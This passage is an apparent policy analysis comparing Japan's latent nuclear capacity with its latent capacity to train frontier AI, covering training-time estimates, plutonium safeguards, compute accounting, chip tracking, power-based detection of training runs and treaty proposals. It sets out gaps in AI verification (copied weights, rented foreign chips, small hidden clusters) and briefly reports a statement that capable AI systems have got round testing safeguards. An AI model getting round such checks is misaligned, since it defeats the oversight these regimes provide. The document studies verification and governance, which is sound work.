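| Today's capability, with new methods | 13 days | 13 days |
| Today's capability, with old methods | 480 days | 480 days |
| The new frontier, with new methods | 1,080 days (3 years) | 7,680 days (21 years) |
| The new frontier, with old methods | 38,880 days (over 100 years) | 276,480 days (over 750 years) |

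Nobody would attempt a training run that lasted decades, so the longest times in the table mean that Japan could not match the frontier without many more chips, new methods or both.

A fixed target would become easier to reach if training became more efficient. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that the methods that developers found in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. A model as good as Fable 5.0 would then take 10^26 operations instead of 3 × 10^26, which would shorten the training run on ABCI 3.0 from 1,430 days to 480.

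The same figures allow a rough comparison with plutonium. For AI, the table below gives the time after which Japan would need twice as long to complete a run that matches the frontier.

| What is left alone | Time to lose half |
|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | About 24,000 years |
| Plutonium-241 | About 14 years |
| An AI machine whose team learns the new methods | 6 months to 1.7 years |
| An AI machine whose team keeps the old methods | 3 to 4 months |

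The two halves of the table measure different kinds of decline. Plutonium physically decays, while the AI machine still works and falls behind only because others advance. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, so the technical standard for a first nuclear weapon stays fixed. If Japan wanted a nuclear force that could survive an attack, it would have to keep up with improvements in adversaries' missiles and defences, but those happen over decades.

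The relevant AI target depends on why someone is assessing the latent capacity. Neighbours who feared that Japan might build a dangerous system would measure its capacity against a fixed target, which gets easier to reach each year. If the Japanese government wanted insurance against being left behind, it would use the frontier, which keeps moving further out of reach.

### How far to trust the arithmetic

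The 13-day figure is very sensitive to a, the yearly improvement factor. With a threefold yearly improvement, which earlier research found for 2012 to 2023, the run would take 53 days. With no improvement, it would take 480 days. Chip failures matter much less. If 10 per cent of the accelerators failed each year, the run would take about 16 days instead of 13.

Ho and colleagues also assumed that methods improve equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson's point about large runs suggests that a small machine would gain less. After two years of sixfold improvement a year, the run would need only about 3 × 10^24 operations, and some methods that help a run of 10^26 would help less with one that small. Progress may also be uneven. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes a sceptical view and attributes much of the past gain to a few large changes,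 such as the switch to the transformer design in 2017 and 2018. A government that waited two years could therefore see little improvement, or could see most of it happen in one month.

The formulas treat a and g as independent, but if g fell, a would probably fall too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in computation also speeds up the discovery of better methods.

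AI capability also varies by task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that used images. A model could be close to acquiring one dangerous skill and far from another. Different measures also show different rates of progress. Radar Digital reports an estimate that, since the start of 2026, OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text four to ten times as fast as they did from 2022 to 2025, without an equal acceleration in what they can do.

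Finally, the formulas cover only the final training run and leave out the months needed to prepare data, run experiments and assemble a team. They also assume that the run starts at once, although waiting would often let it finish sooner. If methods improved steadily at sixfold a year, a team facing a 480-day run could wait about 175 days, complete the run in another 204 and finish about 100 days earlier. In a crisis, though, a government might be reluctant to wait six months.

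### Could Japan keep up without training frontier models?

Japan could buy a new machine. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computation that a given sum buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If Japan replaced its machine after two years for the same price, the new one would be about 1.7 times as fast. Matching the frontier would then take about 640 days if g were 1.5, but still more than twelve years if g were 4.

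Noetra's planned computing centre is a much larger purchase and could perform 10^26 operations in 26 days. But if frontier runs grew fourfold a year, the centre would need 416 days to match one by the end of 2028, so Japan would be only slightly better placed than it is now with ABCI 3.0. To keep its latent capacity, Japan would have to go on making purchases of this kind.

Renting computation abroad would be quicker and would avoid leaving expensive chips idle. It would suit a government that changed its mind in peacetime. It would protect Japan poorly against losing American support, because American companies own most of the large data centres and Washington could block access when Japan needed it.

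If a developer publishes the weights of a model that is a year behind the frontier, every country that downloads it is at most a year behind, whatever has happened to its own machines. This is the strongest reason to doubt that Japan would fall as far behind as the formulas suggest, but it holds only while foreign developers keep releasing strong models, which Japan does not control.

Learning the new methods is harder than the formulas suggest, because companies keep many of them secret. METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Suppose Japan learned methods worth a threefold improvement each year while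 the leaders achieved sixfold. After two years it could reach today's capability in 53 days, but with g at 1.5, matching the frontier would take nearly twelve years.

AI that does AI research could help Japan rediscover those methods, but it would help the leaders too. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company's overall progress is already at least twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. If that meant a sixfold improvement in methods every six months, the unexpanded machine would reach the 13-day mark after one year instead of two, but it would also fall behind the frontier faster.

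A country with few chips would benefit less from AI systems that do research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computation to the power 0.45. A tenfold increase in labour alone therefore speeds up progress about 3.5 times, while a tenfold increase in both speeds it up ten times. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the growth in its research computation is included. The exponents are rough, but the reasoning is sound, since researchers need computation to run experiments. Japan's supply of chips would limit how many AI researchers it could run, and running them would leave fewer chips for their experiments.

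### If the frontier stopped for everyone

The frontier would stop moving away if every country and company agreed not to advance it. Some leading developers now propose slowing it. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews similar plans from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including a speed limit on AI's role in building its successors. These proposals would lower g, but not necessarily to 1, the value at which frontier runs stop growing.

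Under a complete halt, the frontier would stop advancing. If research on methods also stopped, a 480-day training run would still take 480 days two years later, apart from the effect of failing chips, and latent AI capacity would be almost as stable as a stock of plutonium. But research on methods is much harder to stop than large training runs, because many methods can be developed on modest machines. Having less computation for experiments would slow this research, as Whitfill and colleagues' assumption implies.

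If methods kept improving sixfold a year, every country with a large machine would move closer to crossing the agreed limit. A reader, backslashN, raised this problem for "Plan A", a proposal to publish new methods while inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. The plan works only while the unmonitored clusters are too small for dangerous use. Another reader replied that covert projects would be easier than the plan's designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

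An agreement that limited training runs to 10^26 operations would have to lower the limit to about 3 × 10^24 after two years to hold capability constant. The new limit would be slightly more than Japan's National Institute of Informatics used for its model in 2024.

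## Could outsiders check that Japan's AI capacity stayed latent?

If Japan opened its data centres to inspectors, outsiders could probably confirm that the largest known ones were not training a frontier model. They could not yet match the assurance that the IAEA gives about Japan's plutonium, and they might have much less warning if Japan changed its policy. To make a bomb from safeguarded plutonium, somebody would have to take it from places that inspectors watch, whereas an AI chip can switch from serving customers to training a new model overnight without being moved.

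### How inspectors check the nuclear promise

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping, known as material accountancy. Each plant's operator records the nuclear material that arrives, leaves and remains, and the government passes the records to the IAEA. Inspectors check the records against the material by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and analysing samples. The IAEA and Japan each carry out inspections. Japan's took 1,954 person-days in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, including 717 at three reprocessing facilities, although Japan separated no plutonium that year.

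Inspectors rely on cameras and seals between visits. A seal shows them whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent it. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which has not yet opened, IAEA inspectors are due to be present around the clock whenever it separates plutonium. The IAEA and Japan jointly run a laboratory there to analyse samples. According to Shimizu (2026), *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, instruments at the MOX fuel plant next door will take measurements automatically and send them to inspectors.

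These methods work only for material that a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear work. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice. The IAEA made 25 such visits in Japan in 2025. It also checked 89 times that plants still matched the designs Japan had given it.

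If the IAEA finds no sign that a state has diverted declared nuclear material or has undeclared material or activities, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It has done so for Japan every year since 2004, most recently in June 2026 for 2025. The conclusion rests on a thorough search that found nothing, so it is weaker than proof but much stronger evidence than a government's own assurance.

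### What missing plutonium means

"Material unaccounted for" is the difference between the amount of plutonium in a plant's books and the amount measured there. The Cabinet Office recorded a shortfall of 3.2 kg at Japan's reprocessing plants in 2025, less than 0.1 per cent of the 3.8 tonnes there. The fuel fabrication plant had 0.5 kg more than its books showed. Measurement errors and powder or liquid stuck to equipment can cause such differences, so a small shortfall is not in itself evidence of theft.

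The differences at Tokai were much larger. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside equipment at a fuel plant there, and the operator had to clean it out so inspectors could measure it. In January 2003 the government disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than calculated, a shortfall of about 3 per cent. By April, officials had cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg, mostly by revising their estimates of how much had gone into waste or decayed. The IAEA did not conclude that Japan had diverted any, but 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

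A plant as large as Rokkasho would make the problem worse. The IAEA's planning figure for measurement uncertainty at a reprocessing plant is 1 per cent of the material that passes through. If Rokkasho separated 8 tonnes a year, the uncertainty would be:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

That is one standard deviation. A loss would have to be about 3.3 times as large, or 264 kg, for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Taking inventory every month would lower that threshold to about 22 kg by the same calculation, although any error that recurred every month would still add up over the year.

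Defenders of safeguards reply that, in addition to checking the accounts, inspectors use cameras, seals and radiation detectors to cover the few routes by which plutonium can leave a shielded building. A thief would have to get past these as well as hide the loss in the accounts. This is a good answer while the equipment works and inspectors are present. If a camera failed for long enough, inspectors would have to measure the plutonium again, with the same 1 per cent uncertainty.

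### What would an AI inspector count?

Developers and lawmakers already measure training runs in arithmetic operations, so an operation is the closest AI equivalent of a kilogram of plutonium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. They then assess whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a banned training run.

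This produces an AI version of material unaccounted for. Noetra's planned centre, for example, would need about 26 days for 10^26 operations. If inspectors could not explain 1 per cent of its time over a year, or 3.65 days, the missing computation would be:

10^26 × 3.65 ÷ 26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

Whether the missing computation matters depends on the limit set for training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Two would ban training runs above 10^27 operations, and the missing computation would be about 1 per cent of a run that size. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets its limit at 10^24, so the missing computation would be enough for 14 banned runs. The plutonium threshold stays at 8 kg, but an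 AI limit would have to keep falling, so the same accounting error would matter more each year.

Inspectors would also have to look beyond the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is, accounting for all the computation at known data centres, and making sure there are no hidden ones.

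### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. It could reveal that chips were missing, but not what the remaining ones were being used for. No international registry exists. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had located only 15 per cent of them in specific data centres. Japan would be easier to cover than most countries because Nvidia designed nearly all of Japan's AI chips, and Nvidia's sales records would give inspectors a first count.

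Inspectors could start physical checks immediately if governments let them in. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. These checks are the nearest equivalent to IAEA practice and need no new technology, but nobody has the legal right to carry them out in Japan. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the US government require audits of exported chips abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors can also arrive at short notice.

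The bill also allows for chips that report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km. The US semiconductor industry's trade association called such requirements potentially infeasible in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November. The bill is meant to keep chips out of China, and its sponsors admit in a letter published by Senator Cotton's office that "no tool is foolproof". Location reports would not show what a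 chip in Osaka was being used for.

Satellites can usually identify a data centre with about 10,000 H100-type chips, which draws 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Below that size, sites look more and more like ordinary commercial buildings. This threshold comes from one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. A hidden machine as large as ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 chips, might still escape satellites, but its suppliers, staff and electricity company would know about it.

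### Finding out what the chips are doing

A data centre's power use can indicate whether it is training a model, without anyone reading its data. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect 96 per cent or more of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. They used simulated data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms.

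Researchers have also tested sensors on real chips, though only one at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the power use of an Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs, and could tell training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). It caught all 188 periods of undeclared training in a day's test, typically within three seconds, but the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work.

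Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too few to establish a reliable rate. If that rate held, sensors on all 27,500 chips in Noetra's centre would raise about 3,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a frontier run would use thousands of chips at once. But the detector was tested on one chip with a small model, so the experiment can't show how well this would work across a data centre.

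On-chip mechanisms could provide more detail. Many AI chips already have security features that protect customers' data, and developers could extend these to record what the chip has run. Another proposal is to put a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared work. These systems are not ready, and according to the draft agreement with the 10^24 limit, a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips.

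Another approach is to prove that permitted work took place. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular answer. Such proofs could help show that a data centre was serving approved models, but inspectors would still have to establish what it did the rest of the time. Lui's *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026) distinguishes this kind of check from a harder kind that allows training up to a limit. Japan would need the harder kind, because even if it gave up frontier AI it would presumably go on training smaller models for robots and factories.

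Reporting rules would give inspectors declarations to check. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meant for the European market reaches 10^25 operations, or after they learn that it will. A 2023 American order required reports on runs above 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Japan's 2025 AI law set no such threshold. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a stricter arrangement, in which the United States and China would both declare large runs in advance and let monitors observe them. It would aim only to prevent surprise, so development could continue.

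Daley also warns that every extra check may expose secrets. An inspector at a data centre could come close to customers' data, training methods and models, which are worth far more to a competitor than most of what an IAEA inspector sees at a fuel store, so Japanese companies would have good reason to resist inspections. Sensors that measure only electricity reveal less than access to code, but they leave more doubt about what the chips were doing.

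Staff could report violations without any new equipment. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most readily available methods, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. The technical tools are not ready, so David (in Somerville) thinks a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites (*Recent work on AI workload verification*, 2026).

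### How much warning would there be?

The IAEA plans its inspections around estimates of how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb. The closest equivalent for AI is the length of a training run. The table assumes that methods improve sixfold a year and that Japanese teams learn the improved methods.

| Starting point | What the state would have at the end | Time |
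|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | Metal parts for a bomb | 7 to 10 days |
| Separated plutonium in oxide or fresh MOX fuel | Metal parts for a bomb | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | Metal parts for a bomb | 1 to 3 months |
| ABCI 3.0, now | A model trained with 10^26 operations | 480 days |
| ABCI 3.0, end of 2028 | An equally capable model | 13 days |
| Noetra's centre, with today's methods | A model trained with 10^26 operations | 26 days |
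| Noetra's centre, end of 2028 | An equally capable model | 17 hours |

The times leave out different kinds of work, though they look similar. After making the metal parts, Japan would still have to build the rest of the bomb and a way to deliver it, which would take months at best and probably years for a missile warhead. If inspectors noticed missing plutonium within a month, the IAEA's goal for separated material, other governments would probably still have time to respond.

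Inspectors might see nothing forbidden until a frontier training run began, even though preparing for one takes months. If Japan kept its AI capacity latent, it would still do much of that preparation for its smaller models, and the data centre it would use for the frontier run would already be running normally. Preparations for a nuclear weapon are easier to recognise, because few civilian companies need to shape plutonium metal or test explosives around it.

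The value of monitoring would then depend on how quickly it detected the run. A power meter that detected it within five minutes would give outsiders almost the whole 26 days to respond, while inspectors who came every three months might arrive after the run had finished. If the run took only 17 hours, even immediate detection would leave governments little time to agree on a response.

One advantage of AI is that somebody can stop a training run by cutting the power. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort at monitored sites. It would be less reliable if the Japanese government had ordered the run, because foreign inspectors could not easily overrule the government. A partly trained model would also survive the shutdown if the developers had saved it.

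Japan could give outsiders more warning by changing how it used its chips. It could connect them in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links would carry enough data to serve customers but too little to train a large model efficiently. Technicians would have to rewire the data centre before a frontier run, and inspectors could see them doing it. Japan could also leave some chips switched off under seal. This would be the closest equivalent to keeping plutonium in a guarded store, but the expensive chips would age without earning anything.

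### Copied models, small runs and machines abroad

Plutonium accounting works because removing material leaves less behind, but a trained model is a file that can be copied while the original stays intact. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up about 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Japan could therefore acquire a frontier model by theft, by agreement or by downloading published weights, without ever starting a large training run. Power meters would show only that its chips were serving some model. Strong security at the data centres that hold the originals would reduce the risk, but most of those centres are outside Japan.

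Small training runs present a similar problem, because developers can make an existing model much more capable with far less computation than it took to train. The draft agreement with the 10^24 limit sets a separate limit of 10^23 for this later training, and would require monitoring of clusters of as few as 16 H100 chips. Inspectors would then have to cover universities and ordinary companies as well as a few large centres, and also watch the research that makes smaller runs more powerful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for monitoring such research, but they would intrude much further into scientific work than nuclear safeguards do.

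Checking clusters abroad would require the help of other governments. Japan could bring home its plutonium in Europe only by a conspicuous sea voyage, but a Japanese company could rent chips in the United States, control the training from Tokyo and download the finished model within hours. Inspectors in Japan could not detect the training by reading meters there. American officials could learn of the run if they required cloud companies to identify their customers and report large jobs, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include customer checks.

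Any agreement would also have to define which clusters count as Japanese. If the rule covered everything that Japanese companies owned or paid for, SoftBank's investment in American data centres could put part of OpenAI's work under limits meant for Japan. A rule based on who controls the training run would avoid that and cover rented machines, but inspectors would need access to contracts and customer records in every country where Japanese companies rented chips.

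## Would Japan forgo frontier AI and keep the means to build it?

Japan has not pledged to forgo frontier AI, and its government is trying to build more AI at home. Japan is unlikely to make such a pledge alone, but it might accept a limit on training as part of an agreement that also bound the United States and China, especially if the agreement guaranteed its supply of chips and its use of foreign models.

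### What Japan says it wants

Japan's main AI law dates from June 2025. The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), lists "keeping the ability of researching and developing" AI in Japan as one objective and calls the technology important for national security. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government can study misuse and issue guidance. The Act does not limit training or impose penalties.

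The Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes, but the AI law contains no such rule. Japan has therefore legislated to keep its AI capability, as it did with nuclear technology, without making a comparable renunciation.

The Act also requires a national plan. The first, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It warned that Japan lagged behind even some smaller economies in developing AI and that the gap was growing, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025).

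The government replaced its first AI plan within seven months. *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026) introduces the goal of open "AI Sovereignty", which means cooperating with friendly countries while avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company. The plan concentrates on "vertical AI", built for a particular industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots, vehicles and factories. It projects public and private investment of 23.1 trillion yen in vertical AI and 10.5 trillion yen in physical AI by fiscal 2040. *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy* (Li, 2026) reports a government target of 370 trillion yen for all strategic industries over the same period.

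The revised security documents will go further. According to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), a Jiji Press report of 25 November, they will set a goal of third place in AI, after the United States and China, and call for Japan to rely less on other countries for AI. Japan could perhaps reach third place without training a frontier model, so the goal is compatible with a limit that is set high enough. But a government that wants to rely less on foreign AI would find it hard to promise never to build a replacement for it.

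Japan's AI diplomacy focuses on rules for developers. As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. Companies that follow the code are expected to test for risks, report incidents and protect their models, but it does not limit how capable those models can be. On 9 November 2026 Prime Minister Takaichi, who wants Japan to host an AI summit soon, told a French-hosted meeting that advanced AI posed new security challenges, including cyberattacks and loss of control (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026)). In July, according to the Prime Minister's Office, she also announced a review of the AI law so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. Such evaluations would give officials more oversight and perhaps a basis for later limits, but the review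 does not commit Japan to restraining its own AI development.

### What the published proposals would ask

Japan has signed the most recent international text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It commits governments and companies to common methods for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training. An earlier version, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), did not list Japan. It did list the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch version. The Dutch version adds "verification" to the areas where signatories want urgent results.

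The declaration does not prohibit training any AI model. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that a French safety group complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Signing required little change from Japan because the declaration largely matches policies it already had.

In September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) made a stronger statement, warning that capable AI systems have already got round testing safeguards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, which seeks mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. The call is the closest that middle powers (countries with some influence but no leading AI developers of their own) have come to a joint position, but it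 would regulate frontier AI rather than ask them to give it up.

In July, over 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Such a framework would mainly affect American and Chinese companies, though Japan would have to apply it to its own companies too.

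Two draft treaties would impose real limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows some principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The later draft, from MIRI, contains the training limit of 10^24 operations and would have every party promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

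MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let Japan keep Noetra's planned computing centre and the Rapidus factory if it joined and accepted supervision. Only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If Japan stayed out, the parties could take "reasonable measures" to prevent dangerous development there. The NPT is looser, since it lets a country separate plutonium under inspection. MIRI's draft is stricter because it is based on the belief that a single violation anywhere could be catastrophic, which would make a latent capacity like Japan's a danger to supervise closely.

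*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an approach that relies less on promises. It argues that rivals would sabotage a state that tried to dominate through AI, using methods from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat can deter such attempts. It also recommends keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This strategy would not forbid Japan from training a frontier model, but a Japanese project that looked like a bid for dominance could become a target. Japan would face a similar danger while building a nuclear bomb.

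### An AI version of the three principles

No Japanese government has proposed an AI version of the Three Non-Nuclear Principles. The version below is an inference from the nuclear policy, meant to show what Japan might have to give up under such a pledge.

| Nuclear principle | Possible AI version | Main cost to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Not producing | Train no model above an agreed limit | The chance to replace foreign models with its own |
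| Not possessing | Hold no frontier model's weights | A reserve if foreign suppliers cut it off |
| Not permitting introduction | Host no foreign frontier models | Much of the AI that its companies and ministries use |

What Japan would give up under the first promise depends on the limit. A limit of 10^26 operations would rule out nothing that Japanese developers are known to have done. A limit of 10^24 would have ruled out even the National Institute of Informatics' 2024 model, and would probably rule out Noetra's first large model too. The government would also have to decide whether Japanese money could pay for training abroad. If the promise covered finance, SoftBank would have to sell its stake in OpenAI, because a 13 per cent shareholder could not stop OpenAI from training frontier models.

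The second promise would stop Japan from downloading the kind of model it had agreed not to train. But if a foreign company withdrew its service, a copy of the weights on Japanese servers would keep working, at least for a while. The second Basic Plan calls for Japan to be able to keep its AI systems running during disruptions, and it encourages models with published weights. Banning Japan from holding the most capable of these models would work against both aims.

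Japan would give up the most under the third promise. Japanese companies rely heavily on American models, and the government uses frontier AI too. Under the second plan, officials are to use it to search critical government systems for weaknesses before attackers find them. The plan also says 180,000 government employees have access to GENAI, the government's generative AI platform, which lets ministries choose among several models. Giving up foreign frontier models would make these services worse before Japan had equally good models to replace them.

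Much would depend on what "introduction" meant, as it did with American warships. On a narrow reading, Japan would keep foreign model weights out of the country but let people in Tokyo send questions to a model in California. This would preserve most of the economic benefit but send sensitive data abroad and leave Japan dependent on the connection. On a broad reading, using the model remotely would also count as introduction. If the Japanese and American governments avoided choosing between these readings, they would repeat the ambiguity over warships that lasted through the Cold War.

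Japan gives up less by keeping nuclear weapons out of its territory, as the third principle requires, than it would by keeping out frontier AI. It can benefit from American weapons that are kept elsewhere and never used, but its hospitals and factories have to use a language model to benefit from it. A workable AI pledge would therefore probably have to drop the third principle or limit it to particular uses, such as military ones.

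### Consent for plutonium, access for AI

If Japan gave up frontier training, it would want a long-term guarantee of chips and models. The obvious precedent is the advance consent in the 1988 nuclear agreement. An AI agreement could copy that agreement's protections, so that Washington could suspend supplies only in extreme circumstances.

An AI agreement would be a different exchange, however, because it would compensate Japan for forgoing sensitive work. In 1988 Japan received permission to do sensitive nuclear work under inspection, and it had something to bargain with because the United States wanted control over its plutonium. Washington has not publicly objected to a Japanese frontier model, and Nvidia is selling Noetra the chips that could train one. Unless the United States wanted a general limit on frontier AI, it would have little reason to compensate Japan for staying below one.

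The guarantee would also have to bind private companies. The American government held consent rights over nuclear fuel, but OpenAI and Anthropic own their models and can change prices or withdraw a product. An agreement would need to specify which models Japan could use and how soon after release, because a promise of access to "advanced AI" would be worth little if American customers received each model a year earlier.

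Another weakness is that a company could cut off a model within minutes. If Washington suspended its consent for plutonium, Japan would still have its existing stock, and its reactors would continue to run on ordinary fuel. Japan could ask for copies of the weights to be stored on sealed servers in the country and opened only if the supplier broke the agreement. That would make the guarantee more credible, but Japan would then hold frontier weights, so the second promise would need an exception.

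Japan already works with its partners on AI supply chains. *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a joint effort in November, but such cooperation falls far short of a guarantee that would survive a change of government in Washington.

### Reasons to accept

A limit would save Japan money that it could spend on robotics and industrial AI. Without one, the frontier moves so fast that Japan would have to keep buying new machines just to stay the same distance behind. A limit would also be easier to adopt now, because Japan has no frontier developer whose staff and shareholders would fight it, as those of American companies might. Noetra could become such a developer if the government waits.

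Japan also has reason to fear a race between others. A loss of control over an AI model, or a large cyberattack using one, would harm Japan wherever the model came from. Takaichi has raised both dangers. But stopping alone would hardly slow the leaders. Japan's restraint would matter more as part of a wider agreement, which it could help enforce by controlling exports of photoresist and chipmaking tools.

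Japan's alliance with the United States could also give it a reason to accept limits on frontier AI. If Washington wanted a general limit, Japan would have the same reasons to cooperate that it had over nuclear weapons, including its need for American protection. If Washington opposed limits, a Japanese pledge would probably not damage the alliance, but Japan would not gain much in return.

### Reasons to refuse

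Japan's shortage of workers is the main domestic argument for AI. Its population aged 15 to 64 fell from about 87 million in 1995 to under 74 million in 2024. At a meeting in October 2026, Takaichi called the wider use of high-performance AI indispensable to her growth strategy, according to a Chinese report, 观察者网's *高市要拿AI当日本经济“加速器”* (2026). Her government wants it in medicine, care, transport and construction, which are especially short of staff. The shortage is a strong argument against giving up the use of frontier AI, but a weaker one against limiting training, because a care home can use a good system wherever it was trained.

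The cost of foreign services is a better argument for training models at home. In 2024, Japan spent about 6.7 trillion yen more on foreign digital services than it earned from selling its own abroad. That is over six times the maximum the government has offered Noetra over five years. The gap could widen if companies rely on foreign AI for more of their work. But a Japanese frontier model would close only part of it, because it also includes cloud computing, software and online advertising.

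Defence planners would object as well. The second Basic Plan calls for methods of defence that make "maximum use of data and AI", and Takaichi has named defence and cybersecurity among the areas for concentrated investment. Japan's forces could use American models, but a foreign company or government might then decide which military tasks those models could perform. Japan already accepts that the American president makes the final decision on nuclear deterrence, but it would have to accept similar foreign control over software that its forces might use every day.

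All these objections become stronger if Japan doubts that American supply will last. The government's goal of AI sovereignty suggests that Japan already has enough doubt to want insurance. A pledge not to train frontier models would remove one form of that insurance when Japan is also worried about the nuclear umbrella.

### What held the nuclear policy in place

Several things helped to sustain Japan's nuclear restraint, and AI has only weak equivalents.

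Nuclear restraint has a constituency in Japan because of the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Survivors, city governments and civic groups still object when ministers suggest weakening the principles. Japan has no comparable group that associates frontier AI with a national disaster. A serious accident could quickly create one, but a policy that depended on this would come too late to prevent the first accident. In 1954 the contamination of the Lucky Dragon's crew started a national movement against nuclear weapons.

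Japan could also join an existing treaty, the NPT, which so many states had signed by 1970 that staying out would have looked suspicious. No AI treaty with a training limit is open for signature. If Japan pledged now to forgo frontier AI, it would have to explain why it had gone first, and its companies could point to foreign competitors that had promised nothing.

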